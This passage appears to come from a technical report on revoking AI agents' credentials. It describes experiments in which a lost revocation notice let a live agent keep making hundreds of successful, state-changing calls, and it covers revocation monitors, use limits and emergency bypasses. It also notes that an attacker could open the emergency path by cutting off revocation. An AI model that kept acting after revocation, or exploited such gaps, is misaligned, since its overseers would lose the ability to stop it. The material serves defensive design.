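The researchers built a test system on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent notices to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, so Keycloak received no sign of a problem.

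Of the 225 calls in each round, 112 went to the four gateways that the notice couldn't reach. All 112 succeeded, each creating a file or a database row. When the connection was working, none of the 225 calls succeeded. The results were the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines.

The test shows the effect of this kind of break, but its 49.78% failure rate doesn't measure how often real revocations fail, because the researchers chose in advance which calls went to which gateways. Keycloak's feature for sending these notices was also still experimental.

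A further test used a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The agent attempted ten tasks twice under each condition, and the researchers revoked its access just after its first tool call. When every gateway enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation notice didn't get through, the agent made 344 more calls, all successful, which caused 145 changes to files or databases. The agent completed its task in only 4 of the test's 60 runs, so the counts may be different for a more capable agent.

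Polling could not recover a lost notice, because Keycloak stopped listing a pushed notice as pending once the receiver had acknowledged it. To allow recovery, the sender would have to keep each notice open until the gateways themselves confirmed it.

#### Checking that a revocation worked

Liu and colleagues also wrote a monitor that applies their definition and tried it on eight scenarios, one of which was a complete revocation. A simpler rule that counted storage at the receiver as completion wrongly passed the other seven, and a rule that required receipts from every gateway wrongly passed five. The monitor made no mistakes, but the test checked whether it follows the definition it was built to apply.

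The monitor's verdict covers only the gateways on its list, the calls it expected and the period it watched. An unregistered gateway could still be letting the agent through. Confirmation can also take time. Storing receipts from 1,024 gateways took the monitor 3.8 seconds in total, longer than the average revocation in the *Sovereign Execution Broker* test.

For the four gateways that were cut off, *d* in the earlier bound had no limit, so the agent would have kept its access until the stored permission expired. Gateways could instead refuse calls after a few seconds of being unable to confirm their permissions, as the Sovereign Execution Broker does, but this would cause more interruptions.

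A small shop can check a revocation more simply. The developer can try the cancelled token on a harmless order lookup through each gateway, then watch the payment service's own records for refunds in the agent's name.

### Limiting the number of uses

Every method so far depends on somebody noticing the problem. South suggests also limiting how many operations a credential permits, because a fast agent can do a great deal before a time limit ends. If a token allows *n* uses, the bound becomes:

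calls after revocation ≤ min(n, r × min(L, d))

With five uses, the attacker gets at most five refunds from a token, even if it lasts an hour and nobody revokes it.

A token limited to five uses could work 40 times if eight gateways each keep their own count. A shared counter prevents this but requires a network request for every call, much like checking with the issuer each time. Retries also count towards the limit, so an honest agent may run out of uses halfway through a task.

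A use limit can't replace an end date, because a thief could save the remaining uses for months. It also doesn't limit the size of each action, so a token that works only once can still export the whole customer database if its scope allows that.

### Half-finished tasks

Stopping an agent can do harm too. Suppose the support agent has just cancelled a replacement lamp and is about to refund the customer $40 instead. If the shop revokes the agent's access then, the customer gets neither the lamp nor the money. Even a fully confirmed revocation doesn't prevent this, because root-scoped quiescence doesn't guarantee that a task will be finished or reversed.

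The shop's reason for stopping an agent should determine how abruptly it does so. If the shop is only replacing the agent, it can refuse new tasks and give the current ones ten minutes to finish. If an attacker is steering the agent, letting it finish may be what the attacker wants, so the shop should stop it at once and have a person complete the legitimate tasks. The broker's log can help find them, because an authorization record without an outcome often marks where work stopped.

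Liu and colleagues describe intermediate options for high-impact work but don't recommend one policy for every case. A company can pause new calls until the gateways confirm the revocation, check each call with a central service, or end only the affected part of the task.

Designers can also arrange tasks so that interruptions do less damage. In the Paris trip described by Subramanian and Sengupta, the user can revoke the coordinating agent's token as an "emergency stop". Booking services that check the chain of tokens will then refuse the flight and hotel agents as well. If the user did this after the flight agent had paid but before the hotel agent had booked, they would have a flight but no hotel. In Subramanian and Sengupta's design, the agents first place temporary holds and pay only after the user has approved the whole plan, so a stop during planning would leave only temporary holds.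 A stop during the payments could still leave the trip partly booked.

### Emergency access that ends by itself

A broker that refuses everything during an outage can also prevent staff from repairing the fault. Hartman addresses this with the 30-minute bypass, which two people must authorise. An agent making two calls a second could take 3,600 actions in that time without a policy check, so the bypass should also limit amounts and operations.

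The draft doesn't specify whether credentials issued during the bypass expire when it ends. If staff obtain a one-hour token in the 29th minute, that token outlasts the bypass by 59 minutes. The broker should set every emergency token to expire no later than the bypass does. Jobs that staff schedule during the emergency need a fresh check if they run after it ends.

The *Sovereign Execution Broker* does not let agents use its emergency path. A human operator signs an override under a separate policy, and the broker verifies the signature, raises an alert and records the action. If agents could use this path, an attacker could gain access by cutting off the revocation service, because the broker would then refuse ordinary requests and open the emergency path.

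When the revocation service has failed, nobody can use it to cancel a mistaken override. Each override should therefore contain a fixed end time, which the broker can still check against its own clock. Extending that time should require a new authorization from two people.
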